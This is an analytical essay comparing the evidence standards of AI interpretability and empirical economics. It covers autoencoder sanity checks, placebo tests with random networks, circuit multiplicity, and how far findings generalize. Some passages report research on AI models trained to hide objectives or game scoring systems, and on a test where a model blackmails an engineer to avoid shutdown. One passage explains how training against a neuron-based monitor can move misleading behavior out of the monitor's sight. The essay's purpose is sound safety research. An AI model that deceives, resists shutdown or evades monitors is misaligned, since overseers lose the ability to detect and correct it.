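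Researchers can also plant features in artificial data. The case for sparse autoencoders depends on the idea that a layer represents many more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction, with only a few active at a time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations that fit this description exactly. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 of 3,200 possible directions. They then trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

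| Type of autoencoder | Recovered when all features were equally common | Recovered when some were much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When some features were rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Researchers would usually consider that a fairly good result, but the autoencoders missed most of the features. They recovered mainly the most common ones, which could be up to 20,000 times as common as the rarest. Training minimizes the average error, and a feature that is almost never active hardly affects the average. This is worrying because a feature that matters for safety, such as one for deceiving the user, may well be rare. Real features may be easier or harder to recover than the ones in this test, which pointed in random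 directions and became active independently of one another.

### Models with a hidden trait

In these tests, the researcher knows which behavior to explain. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, instead tested whether investigators could discover a trait without knowing what to look for. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring systems that developers use in training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. This suggests that access helps, but it doesn't show how much studying the model's internals contributed, because the successful teams could also search its training data.

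*AuditBench* (2026) compares individual tools. Each of its 56 models was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or being loyal to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that use other models to generate varied prompts and need no access to the internals of the model being investigated. Interpretability tools sometimes helped. But some tools that produced good evidence when tested alone did not make the agent more successful, perhaps because it used them badly or misread the results.

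Success also depended on how the developers had planted the behavior. The agent found the behavior more easily in models trained on documents describing it than in models trained on examples of it. An auditing score therefore partly measures how well the behavior was hidden.

### Random networks as a placebo

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

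*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result from a version of BERT, an early language model from Google, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove them, but a probe trained on the same activations still did better than guessing.

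The probe succeeds because even a random network consistently turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different numbers, which a probe can learn to tell apart. Comparing the probe's accuracy with guessing therefore credits BERT's training with information that was already in the words.

The proposed solution is to apply the same method to B random versions of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

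If 4 of 100 random versions match the trained network, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. The researchers tried this on three kinds of information. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random versions. Third, the researchers tested whether a small Pythia model's activations reveal where places are on the map. The numbers that represent the place names at the model's input already accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the last layer.

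In the third test the researchers randomized the layers but kept the trained numbers for each token, so the comparison shows what the layers contributed. Randomizing everything, as in the tests on BERT, shows what training as a whole contributed. In both cases the random networks are the control group. Imbens and Xu's placebo test had to rely on earnings from before the job program, but a network researcher can make a hundred untrained copies.

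Sparse autoencoders can also find apparently meaningful features in random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on random versions of the same models. A language model described what activated each feature, then used the description to judge whether the right words had been highlighted in new passages. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The scores fell close to chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it occurred.

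But in the random networks, most features responded to one or a few particular tokens, whatever the layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The scores measure how easy a feature is to describe, so a feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday" can score well. Heap and colleagues allow that the autoencoders may accurately describe a random network, which does little more than pass on the structure of its input.

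Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they started each feature in a random direction and kept it within about 37 degrees of that direction. The table compares ordinary autoencoders with these and other partly random ones, using activations from real language models.

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
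| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features indicate known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success of targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that we can't use these measures to tell whether an autoencoder has found the model's own features. They don't show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing, since a limit of 37 degrees still leaves room for useful learning. The last row matters most for causal claims. If editing a partly random feature works as well as editing an ordinary one, a successful edit is weak evidence that the feature is a natural unit of the model.

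### Counting every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check every circuit. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits that each still gave the right answers after they removed the rest of the network.

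They then tried to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose it adds the two inputs, A and B, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "A or B", but with a threshold of 1.5 it computes "A and B". Both descriptions are accurate, but they can lead to different accounts of how the network works.

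Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that might be carrying out their steps. They accepted a match only if copying those neurons' activations from one run to another always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. This stricter test still left 159 matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

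The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Large language models have far more neurons and tasks, so these results don't show which effect would be larger in them.

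Many of the explanations pass because the tests are easy. A circuit for XOR, for example, has to get only four cases right. In economics, too, many explanations can fit the same prices and quantities until something like a frost shifts supply. More varied interventions can likewise rule out explanations of a network. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two pathways can each produce the right answer. Intervening on single components determines which explanation is correct, while preferring the smallest circuit doesn't.

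Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not always be necessary. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This is a good argument when rival explanations give the same predictions for everything a researcher might want to predict. It fails if two circuits match on the tested prompts but give different predictions for a new prompt or for the effect of an edit.

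Recent studies of language models disagree about whether different circuits found for the same task are usually interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and found circuits that had different components but were interchangeable in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own alternative circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. A researcher who finds several circuits therefore has to test whether they behave alike.

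In larger models, researchers can still list every explanation within a small group of components. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for two-step questions. The answer to one is Scar, but the model must first identify the main character of *The Lion King* as Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a run on the first step alone. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

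Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Calling the original 12 "the neurons responsible" would be wrong in these cases, even though the experiment on them was sound. Separate groups were more common when the model's initial confidence in its answer was lower, but Yavuz chose the cutoff between high and low confidence after seeing some of the results.

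### Matching any network to any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched the steps of an algorithm to groups of neurons. Researchers often allow a more flexible match, in which a function φ first converts a layer's activations h into a new set of variables. To test whether one of these variables corresponds to a step in the algorithm, they replace its value with the one from another run and convert back:

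new activations = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one variable taken from φ(h′))

Here h′ is the layer's activations in the other run. The match passes if the network's output then changes as the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search looks for a φ that passes as often as possible, and normally considers only rotations.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if φ can be any reversible function, a network that performs a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that for each possible output, every layer has activations that would produce it, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm. A sufficiently complicated φ can then work out the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and choose new activations that give the required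 output. Because φ can do all this, a perfect match doesn't show that the network itself runs the algorithm.

This can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the task with Mary and John and an algorithm whose only internal step records the order of the names. With a flexible φ, they matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. A φ restricted to rotations and reflections came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained. The proof doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn a suitable φ from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues measured success on examples they had not used to find φ, so simple memorization doesn't explain their results.

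*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relates the theorem to an old worry in philosophy, that a loose enough definition of computation implies that every physical system runs every program. It stresses that the result depends on placing no limits on φ. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that allowing only simple functions is not enough, since even a rotation can pick out a dormant pathway. In its example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether a language model chooses a singular or a plural verb, because the chosen direction combines an inert neuron with the direction that controls grammatical number.

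Simple functions are still much safer than complicated ones, because Sutter and colleagues couldn't use them to find the algorithm in random networks. But limiting φ to simple functions means assuming that the network represents information simply. Economists would call this an identifying assumption, and a successful match can't prove it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that such matches aren't unique and uses them for the more modest purpose of comparing the circuits of different networks.

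### Neurons or features

Before testing whether part of a network causes a behavior, researchers have to decide what counts as a part. Neurons are built into the network, but features depend on the autoencoder used to find them. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one, and other features in the larger one were combinations of those in the smaller one. Researchers choose the autoencoder's size, so two researchers could name different causes of the same behavior without either making an experimental error.

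Many researchers adopted features because they believed single neurons mix unrelated concepts, a belief now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if we consider their positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

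If this holds for other models, neurons have a clear advantage for causal experiments, because everyone who studies a given model will work with the same units. Using neurons would also remove one source of error, since nobody would have to train an autoencoder that might miss most of the features. But a concept may still be spread over many neurons, and researchers would have to decide which ones to group together.

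Clearly defined units don't guarantee a correct interpretation either. Yavuz describes a demonstration by Goodfire in which removing 18 neurons made a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons. This is good evidence that the group matters. But in another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small model that passed the same kind of check, even though they didn't appear to carry any information about the question.

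The model had to choose the right capital city from two options. Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for reworded questions and new ones. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals, almost nothing changed, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference for the right answer depended on these neurons being active, but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular answer, such as Paris.

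### What passing would show about a frontier model

A failure on one of these tests is easier to interpret than a success. If a method finds the same thing in a random network as in a trained one, that finding is not evidence of anything the model has learned, however large the model is. Passing shows only that a method works on systems like those tested. Companies' most advanced models are much larger than any transformer with a fully known circuit, and nobody can list all the possible explanations of what they do.

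Some of the tests can still be run on such models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can make a placebo without retraining anything, by randomizing part of the network or rotating a layer's activations at random. Twenty random versions are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. A developer can also plant a trait in a copy of the advanced model and ask investigators to find it. The copy has the same size and design as the original, but a trait planted by a short period of extra training may leave clearer traces than one that developed gradually over the whole of training.

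Suppose that investigators find 90 percent of planted traits and raise false alarms about 5 percent of unaltered copies. If they had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the real model had a dangerous trait, then finding nothing should reduce it to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent. But if they would find only 30 percent of traits that arose naturally, finding nothing reduces the chance only to about 8 percent. Planted traits can't show which of these figures is closer to the truth.

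## Whether findings hold in new places, new prompts and new models

An experiment can measure an effect exactly in one setting, but the effect may differ in another. A finding has external validity if it holds for people, places or systems other than those in the study.

Suppose that a job program's true effect varies between cities with standard deviation v, and that a study in one city estimates the effect there with standard error s. Another city uses the estimate to predict what the program would do for its own residents. Each city may differ from the average, so the variance of the prediction error is

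s² + 2v²

If s is 4 and v is 3, the typical error is √34, or about 5.8. With a perfect experiment, where s is 0, it is still √18, or about 4.2. Averaging perfect experiments from seven cities reduces it to about 3.2, but adding more cities can't bring it below 3 unless researchers learn why the effect varies. Interpretability researchers can rerun a network until s is almost 0, but this doesn't reduce v, whether the new setting is another kind of prompt or another model.

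### The same program in different places

In development economics, v is often large. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found that the effects of programs in poor countries varied a lot across evaluations. The study covered 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of program, according to Vivalt's 2019 presentation of it. For the typical program and outcome, earlier results correctly predicted whether a similar study would find a positive or negative effect 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. *Generalisability*, a chapter on the design of trials, gives 61 percent for the published version.

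A few findings held up much better in new settings. Earlier studies correctly predicted the direction of the effect at least 90 percent of the time, both for bed nets on malaria and for conditional cash payments, like those in Mexico's Progresa program, on school enrollment. For microcredit (small loans to poor households), the predictions were barely better than chance on most outcomes.

Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, looked at microcredit more closely by pooling seven randomized trials. They took place in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia, Morocco and the Philippines, and the loans ranged from about 12 percent interest a year in Ethiopia to 100 percent in Mexico. Meager's model treats each trial's estimate as the true effect in that country plus sampling error, and each true effect as a draw from a common distribution.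 In its simplest form, it moves each estimate toward the overall average by the fraction

ω = s² / (s² + v²)

The Bosnian trial, for example, estimated that access to loans raised a household's business profits by about $38 every two weeks, with a standard error of about $20. If the overall average were $7 and v were $10, ω would be 400/500, or 0.8, and the model would lower the Bosnian estimate to about $13.

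Across the seven countries, Meager estimated an average gain of about $7 every two weeks, compared with average profits of $95 without the extra access. The average effect had about a 15 percent chance of being negative and at most a 15 percent chance of exceeding $13. Households that had never run a business gained almost nothing. Those with experience gained more on average, but the amount varied widely between countries. In *Misunderstanding the average impact of microcredit*, Bateman and Duvendack (2019) accuse Meager of trying to excuse microcredit's disappointing record. The charge seems unfair, since Meager concluded that the effects were unlikely to transform anyone's life and might be negligible.

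Meager attributed about 60 percent of the variation between the microcredit trials to sampling error and judged their external validity reasonable. Vivalt's figure across many programs was 9 percent. This share has the same formula as ω, so a lower figure can reflect more precise studies rather than results that generalize less. With v fixed at 3, the share is 90 percent if s is 9 and 10 percent if s is 1. Household profits are hard to measure precisely, so the microcredit trials appear to agree partly because none of them could have shown a moderate disagreement. Vivalt recommends using v² itself to judge how well results generalize.

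*Uncertainty in Empirical Economics* (Schorfheide and You, 2025) tests whether published standard errors indicate how much the next study's estimate is likely to differ. It uses earlier estimates to build a range that should contain a new estimate 80 percent of the time if all the studies measure the same effect. For microcredit, the range contained the new estimate 73 percent of the time, but there were only 15 predictions, and other ways of grouping the studies gave figures as low as 53 percent.

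The ranges did much worse for nudges, light-touch interventions such as a reminder letter or a phone call. In trials by two American government teams, the ranges contained the new estimate only 38 or 42 percent of the time, depending on the grouping. The true effects in a typical group varied by about 15 times the average standard error. Some of this variation came from mixing different nudges and outcomes in the same group, so the figure overstates how much one nudge's effect varies from place to place.

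### Kenya's contract teachers

The organization running a program can matter as much as the place. Trials in several countries had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short-term, low-paid contracts. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested whether this would still work if a government did the hiring. They randomly divided 192 Kenyan primary schools into three equal groups. One could hire a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, another could hire one on the same terms through the Ministry of Education, and the third got no extra teacher.

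The table gives the effects on test scores, in standard deviations.

| Method | Charity | Government | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison with the control schools | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adjusted for the schools' earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Difference-in-differences | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

Bold and colleagues preferred the adjusted estimates, in which the gains disappear under the government. The adjustment makes sense because the groups' scores already differed by chance before the program began. But the result is less secure than a summary would suggest, because the unadjusted comparison shows almost no difference between the charity and the government, and the standard errors of the two larger differences are about 0.1. Vivalt's collection of studies gives the result some support, since government programs in it had smaller effects than those run by charities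 or academics, even after allowing for study size.

The contracts had the same written terms, and the two groups of schools were about equally likely to find a teacher. But the government's teachers waited longer for their pay, and their schools received fewer monitoring visits. Longer pay delays were associated with smaller gains in scores.

### When everyone gets the treatment

Another possible cause was the size of the government's plans. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, nearly one for every school. The national teachers' union responded by demanding permanent jobs and union wages for all of them. Teachers whose contracts are renewed for good work have less reason to work hard if they expect the union to win everyone a permanent job. Bold and colleagues found what they call tentative evidence that the dispute had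 weakened this incentive, but only among the teachers employed by the government. A trial with one extra teacher in each of 64 schools would probably not have provoked the union.

Prices can also change when a program grows. In the coffee market discussed earlier, buyers want Q = 100 − 2P and sellers offer Q = 40 + P, so the price is 20 and the quantity is 60. Suppose 60 identical farms each sell 1 unit, and a new growing method adds a quarter of a unit to a farm's output. A trial on a few farms hardly affects the price, so revenue on each of those farms rises from 20 to 25.

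If every farm adopts the method, sellers offer Q = 55 + P. The price falls to 15, and each farm's revenue falls to 17.5. The method did raise revenue by 5 on the farms that tried it in the trial, but the national program lowers revenue by 2.5 on every farm, although coffee drinkers gain. Comparing farms within the same market would not reveal this loss, because even at the new price a farm that uses the method earns 3.75 more than one that does not.

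*Scaling-up Proven Education Interventions* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2012) quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that evidence about a policy's effects is not enough to predict what will happen when a government adopts it. Randomizing whole communities, as five of the seven microcredit trials did, captures effects on a borrower's neighbors but misses changes in national prices or politics.

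### Deaton and Cartwright's objection

In 2018 Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that a trial's result cannot tell us where else it will hold. An intervention usually works only in combination with other conditions, which they call support factors. Suppose that free textbooks raise scores by 10 points for pupils who can read the language they are written in, and by nothing for the rest. Then

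average effect = share of pupils who can read the books × 10

Suppose textbooks raise test scores by 10 points, but only for students who can read them. The average gain will be 6 points in a district where 60 percent of students can read the books, and 1 point where only 10 percent can. Researchers who know how the gain depends on reading ability can easily predict the second result, but they can't infer that relationship from the 6-point average alone. Deaton and Cartwright concluded that researchers need to know why a treatment works before they can apply the result elsewhere, and that this knowledge has to come partly from theory and other kinds of evidence.

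Economists who run trials reply that they can use trials to find the support factors. Bold and colleagues present their study as an example, because it randomized who ran the program, which earlier trials had held fixed. They also varied how much teachers were paid, who hired them, and whether parents were trained to oversee them. The gain was largest, at 0.4 standard deviations, when schools combined higher pay with trained parents.

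Researchers can test whether a finding depends on any condition they think to vary, but each new condition divides the sample further. Bold and colleagues assigned only 16 schools to their most successful combination. Comparing existing trials is cheaper but less conclusive. Meager found that features of the loans, such as interest rates, predicted how results differed between countries better than the way researchers ran the trials did. But the comparison covered only seven countries, and several features varied at once, so it can only suggest what to test next.

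*Sign Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* shows that two studies need essentially the same design before comparing their results reveals anything about external validity. If a study in Kenya and one in India use different reading tests, a difference in their results might come from the tests. Researchers also have to say what they expect to carry over. *Elements of External Validity* distinguishes generalizing the size of an effect from generalizing only its direction. Generalizing only the direction requires weaker assumptions and may be enough to decide whether a program is worth trying.

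### The Lucas critique

Even in the same place, a relationship may stop holding once a government relies on it. Robert Lucas argued this in 1976 about the models economists used to advise on policy. People's behavior depends on what they expect the government to do, so a relationship measured under one policy can change when the policy changes.

Suppose that unemployment, in percent, follows

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

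Suppose a central bank keeps inflation close to 2 percent for years, and people come to expect 2 percent. An economist who plots unemployment against inflation finds the line unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. The line fits well and suggests that raising inflation to 6 percent would cut unemployment to 3 percent. But if the bank keeps inflation at 6 percent, people will come to expect that too, and unemployment will return to 5 percent.

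The economist would have made this mistake even if the bank had chosen each month's inflation by lottery, with an average of 2 percent. The lottery would have let the economist measure the effect of an unexpected rise correctly, but people would come to expect a permanent rise. In Haavelmo's terms, only the equation that includes expectations is autonomous.

A similar problem arises when developers train a network on a signal from inside it. Suppose that two neurons can each make a model mislead its users, so that

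tendency to mislead = neuron 1 + neuron 2

Neuron 2 is always 0 in the current model, so a monitor that reads neuron 1 detects every case. The developers then train the model to keep neuron 1 at 0. Training could remove the behavior, leaving both neurons at 0. But the monitor would also read 0 if training shifted the behavior to neuron 2, and the model would be as misleading as before.

This can happen without the network anticipating the monitor, because training favors any change to the weights that reduces the penalty, and both changes do. If the developers only watch neuron 1 and never train on it, the weights stay the same and so does the relationship, at least on familiar kinds of input. Even then, choosing between several trained models by their monitor readings can make the signal somewhat less reliable, because it favors any model whose misleading behavior the monitor misses.

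### Training on cases like the test

A test score can lose its meaning in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model, from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. The test gave the model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. They fine-tuned the model on several sets of examples, then measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

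| Extra training data | Tokens (millions) | Misbehavior on the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, with an AI that behaves well | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, with an AI that also explains its ethical reasons | 30 | About 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | About 1 |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | About 1 |

Training on similar dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate automated audits, which covered other situations. After this training, a low rate of misbehavior on the test was much weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere than it would have been before. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehavior harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

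The advice data also did better on the audits, even though the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Claude had rewritten each answer in that data to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, and without that step the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent. The quality of the answers therefore mattered a great deal, so the result doesn't show that training generalizes best when it doesn't resemble the test.

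Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical fine-tuning, but the models ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. The earlier training was something like a support factor for the fine-tuning. A developer who copies another company's fine-tuning data might therefore get a different result.

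Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly." Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Some findings do hold in new settings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training to fix ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents aimed directly at raising scores on public benchmarks, but their best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark they had not used, in longer audits, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. This may be because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which is harder to do with a narrow fix.

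### Circuits on other prompts and in other models

Findings about a network's components can also fail to carry over when nobody has trained on them. New prompts are the easiest case to check. If a patch works on all 500 prompts in a random sample of users' requests, its failure rate on such requests is probably below 3/500, or 0.6 percent, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in at least 95 percent of samples. This bound does not apply to other kinds of requests, and small changes to a prompt can matter. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the prompt's story had a name other than Claude.

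When Nainani and colleagues repeated both names in the prompt, the model still used the heads in the circuit for indirect objects. Jack Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger GPT-2 Medium has a similar circuit. About 78 percent of the heads in that circuit were also involved in a task that asks for the color of an object.

Individual neurons carry over much less well between models that differ only in their random seed. Training can put the same function in a different place each time, so a researcher has to search the second model for a match. Wes Gurnee and colleagues did this in 2024 for five versions of GPT-2 and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs. Even within a single model, features can depend on the seed of the autoencoder. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained large autoencoders on the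 same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, and only about 30 percent of the features matched.

Descriptions of what a circuit does seem to generalize better than lists of its parts. Curt Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The models acquired the same kinds of component after similar amounts of training. The heads that performed a given function sometimes changed during training, but the overall procedure stayed the same. Self-repair also appears in several families of models.

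A researcher can therefore make a claim more general by leaving out detail. "Some heads copy the name that has not been repeated" may be true of many models, but someone who wants to edit a particular model needs to know which heads do this. Even the number of neurons needed to change the answer to Yavuz's *Lion King* question differed between models.

Comparisons between models also need a consistent design, as *Sign Congruence, External Validity, and Replication* requires for studies of people. If one researcher uses zero ablation on GPT-2 and another uses mean ablation on Llama, they may find different circuits because their methods differ. This problem is easier to fix than in economics, since a researcher with both sets of weights can run the same code on each model.

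### Old models and new ones

Economists cannot copy an economy, and it changes while they study it. They cannot return to 1991 to find out why smaller classes seemed to help Israeli pupils then but not later. GPT-2 Small, however, still computes exactly what it did in 2019, so a correct finding about its response to a given prompt will stay correct for as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights.

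But few people still use GPT-2, and newer models are replaced within months. By the time Kutasov and colleagues published their results on Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2026, Anthropic had already released its Claude 4.6 models. The researchers had deliberately used older models, whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail test. Published research can change people's behavior too, but it is rarely part of their early learning, whereas a newer model's initial training might have included text about the test. That alone might change how the model responds to it.

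Methods for monitoring models may also work less well on the next generation. Many developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that caught nearly all misbehavior in an older model might catch less in a newer one, even if nobody had trained either model to evade the monitor.

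Meager could use results from seven countries to predict the effect of microcredit in an eighth by assuming that the eighth was broadly comparable. That assumption is harder to make about the next AI model, which will probably be more capable than all its predecessors and trained differently. Testing ten existing models provides less evidence than testing ten independent ones if they share a design and much of their training data. However, researchers with access to the new model's weights can soon test the prediction. Repeating a set of patches on a new model can take less than a day, whereas the seven microcredit trials lasted between 14 and 40 months.

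## Audits of published findings in both fields

A published finding may fail in a new setting because the setting is different or because the finding was never true. Economists have tried to measure how often their published findings are false. Interpretability researchers have begun auditing their field more recently, and the main audit so far concerns how papers support their claims, not whether the findings are true.

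### How many significant results are false

Economists usually use the t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, to judge whether an effect could be due to chance. If the true effect is zero and the standard error is correct, the t-statistic falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5 percent of the time. Economists call a result outside that range significant and reject the null hypothesis that there is no effect.

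More than 5 percent of significant results can be false, even when every test uses the 5 percent significance level. *How Credible is the Credibility Revolution?* (Lang 2023) illustrates this with a coin that is either fair or has two heads. If the coin lands heads 13 times in 18 tosses, the usual test rejects the hypothesis that it is fair, because a fair coin lands heads at least that often slightly less than 5 percent of the time. But the coin must be fair, since a two-headed coin can't land tails.

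The share of significant results that are false depends on how many of the tested effects are really zero. It also depends on the tests' power, which is the chance that a test detects an effect that exists:

false share = Z × a / (Z × a + (1 − Z) × power)

If half of all tested effects are zero, 5 percent of those appear significant anyway, and power is 80 percent, then about 6 percent of significant results are false. John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the median power of economics studies is 18 percent. At that power, the share of false results among significant ones rises to 22 percent.

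Nobody can observe Z, so Lang inferred it from 2,082 significant results in leading economics journals. Most came from studies that used randomized trials or the other designs of the credibility revolution. Lang kept only the results each article emphasized, and dropped those with t-statistics above 10 because researchers in those cases seldom doubt that an effect exists. When true effects are zero, t-statistics of 3 or 4 are very rare, so the number of results drops steeply above 1.96. When effects are real and vary in size, the number falls more gradually. A steeper drop therefore suggests that more of the tested effects are zero.

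In Lang's basic model, 9.6 percent of the significant results are false. But when Lang left out the results with t-statistics closest to 1.96, the estimated share of zero effects rose from 45 to 67 percent, which should not happen if the model is right. The preferred model therefore allows for journals rejecting some barely significant results and for reported standard errors being too small. In that model, t-statistics vary an estimated 1.64 times as much as they should. The table shows roughly what each model implies for 1,000 tested effects.

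| | Basic model | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that are zero | 450 | 610 |
| Zero effects that appear significant | 23 | 141 |
| Real effects | 550 | 390 |
| Real effects that appear significant | 217 | 200 |
| False share of significant results | 10% | 41% |

In the preferred model, 65 percent of results with a t-statistic just above 1.96 are false. The t-statistic must reach 5.48 for the chance of a false result to fall to 5 percent, and only 18 percent of significant results have one that high. Lang's 2025 journal version gives the same 41 and 65 percent.

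### Objections to the 41 percent

Most of the difference between the two models comes from the standard errors. If they are correct, 5 percent of zero effects appear significant, compared with 23 percent if t-statistics vary 1.64 times as much as they should. Lang cites several studies in which economists' standard errors were too small, so an adjustment in this direction is reasonable. But Lang inferred its size from the same t-statistics, and a different mix of true effects might have produced a similar pattern. The estimated false share is also imprecise, with a standard error of 9.4 percentage points and a range of about 23 to 60 percent. When Lang used one result per article, the false share was 35 percent and the adjustment to the standard errors was no longer statistically significant.

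*Credibility in Economics* arrives at a much lower figure. It applies a method called z-curve to 167,753 estimates from 368 meta-analyses, which are studies that combine earlier results. According to z-curve, about 27 percent of all tests would be significant if researchers reported every result. The false share is largest if tests detect every real effect, which gives an upper limit of

(1/0.27 − 1) × 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.14

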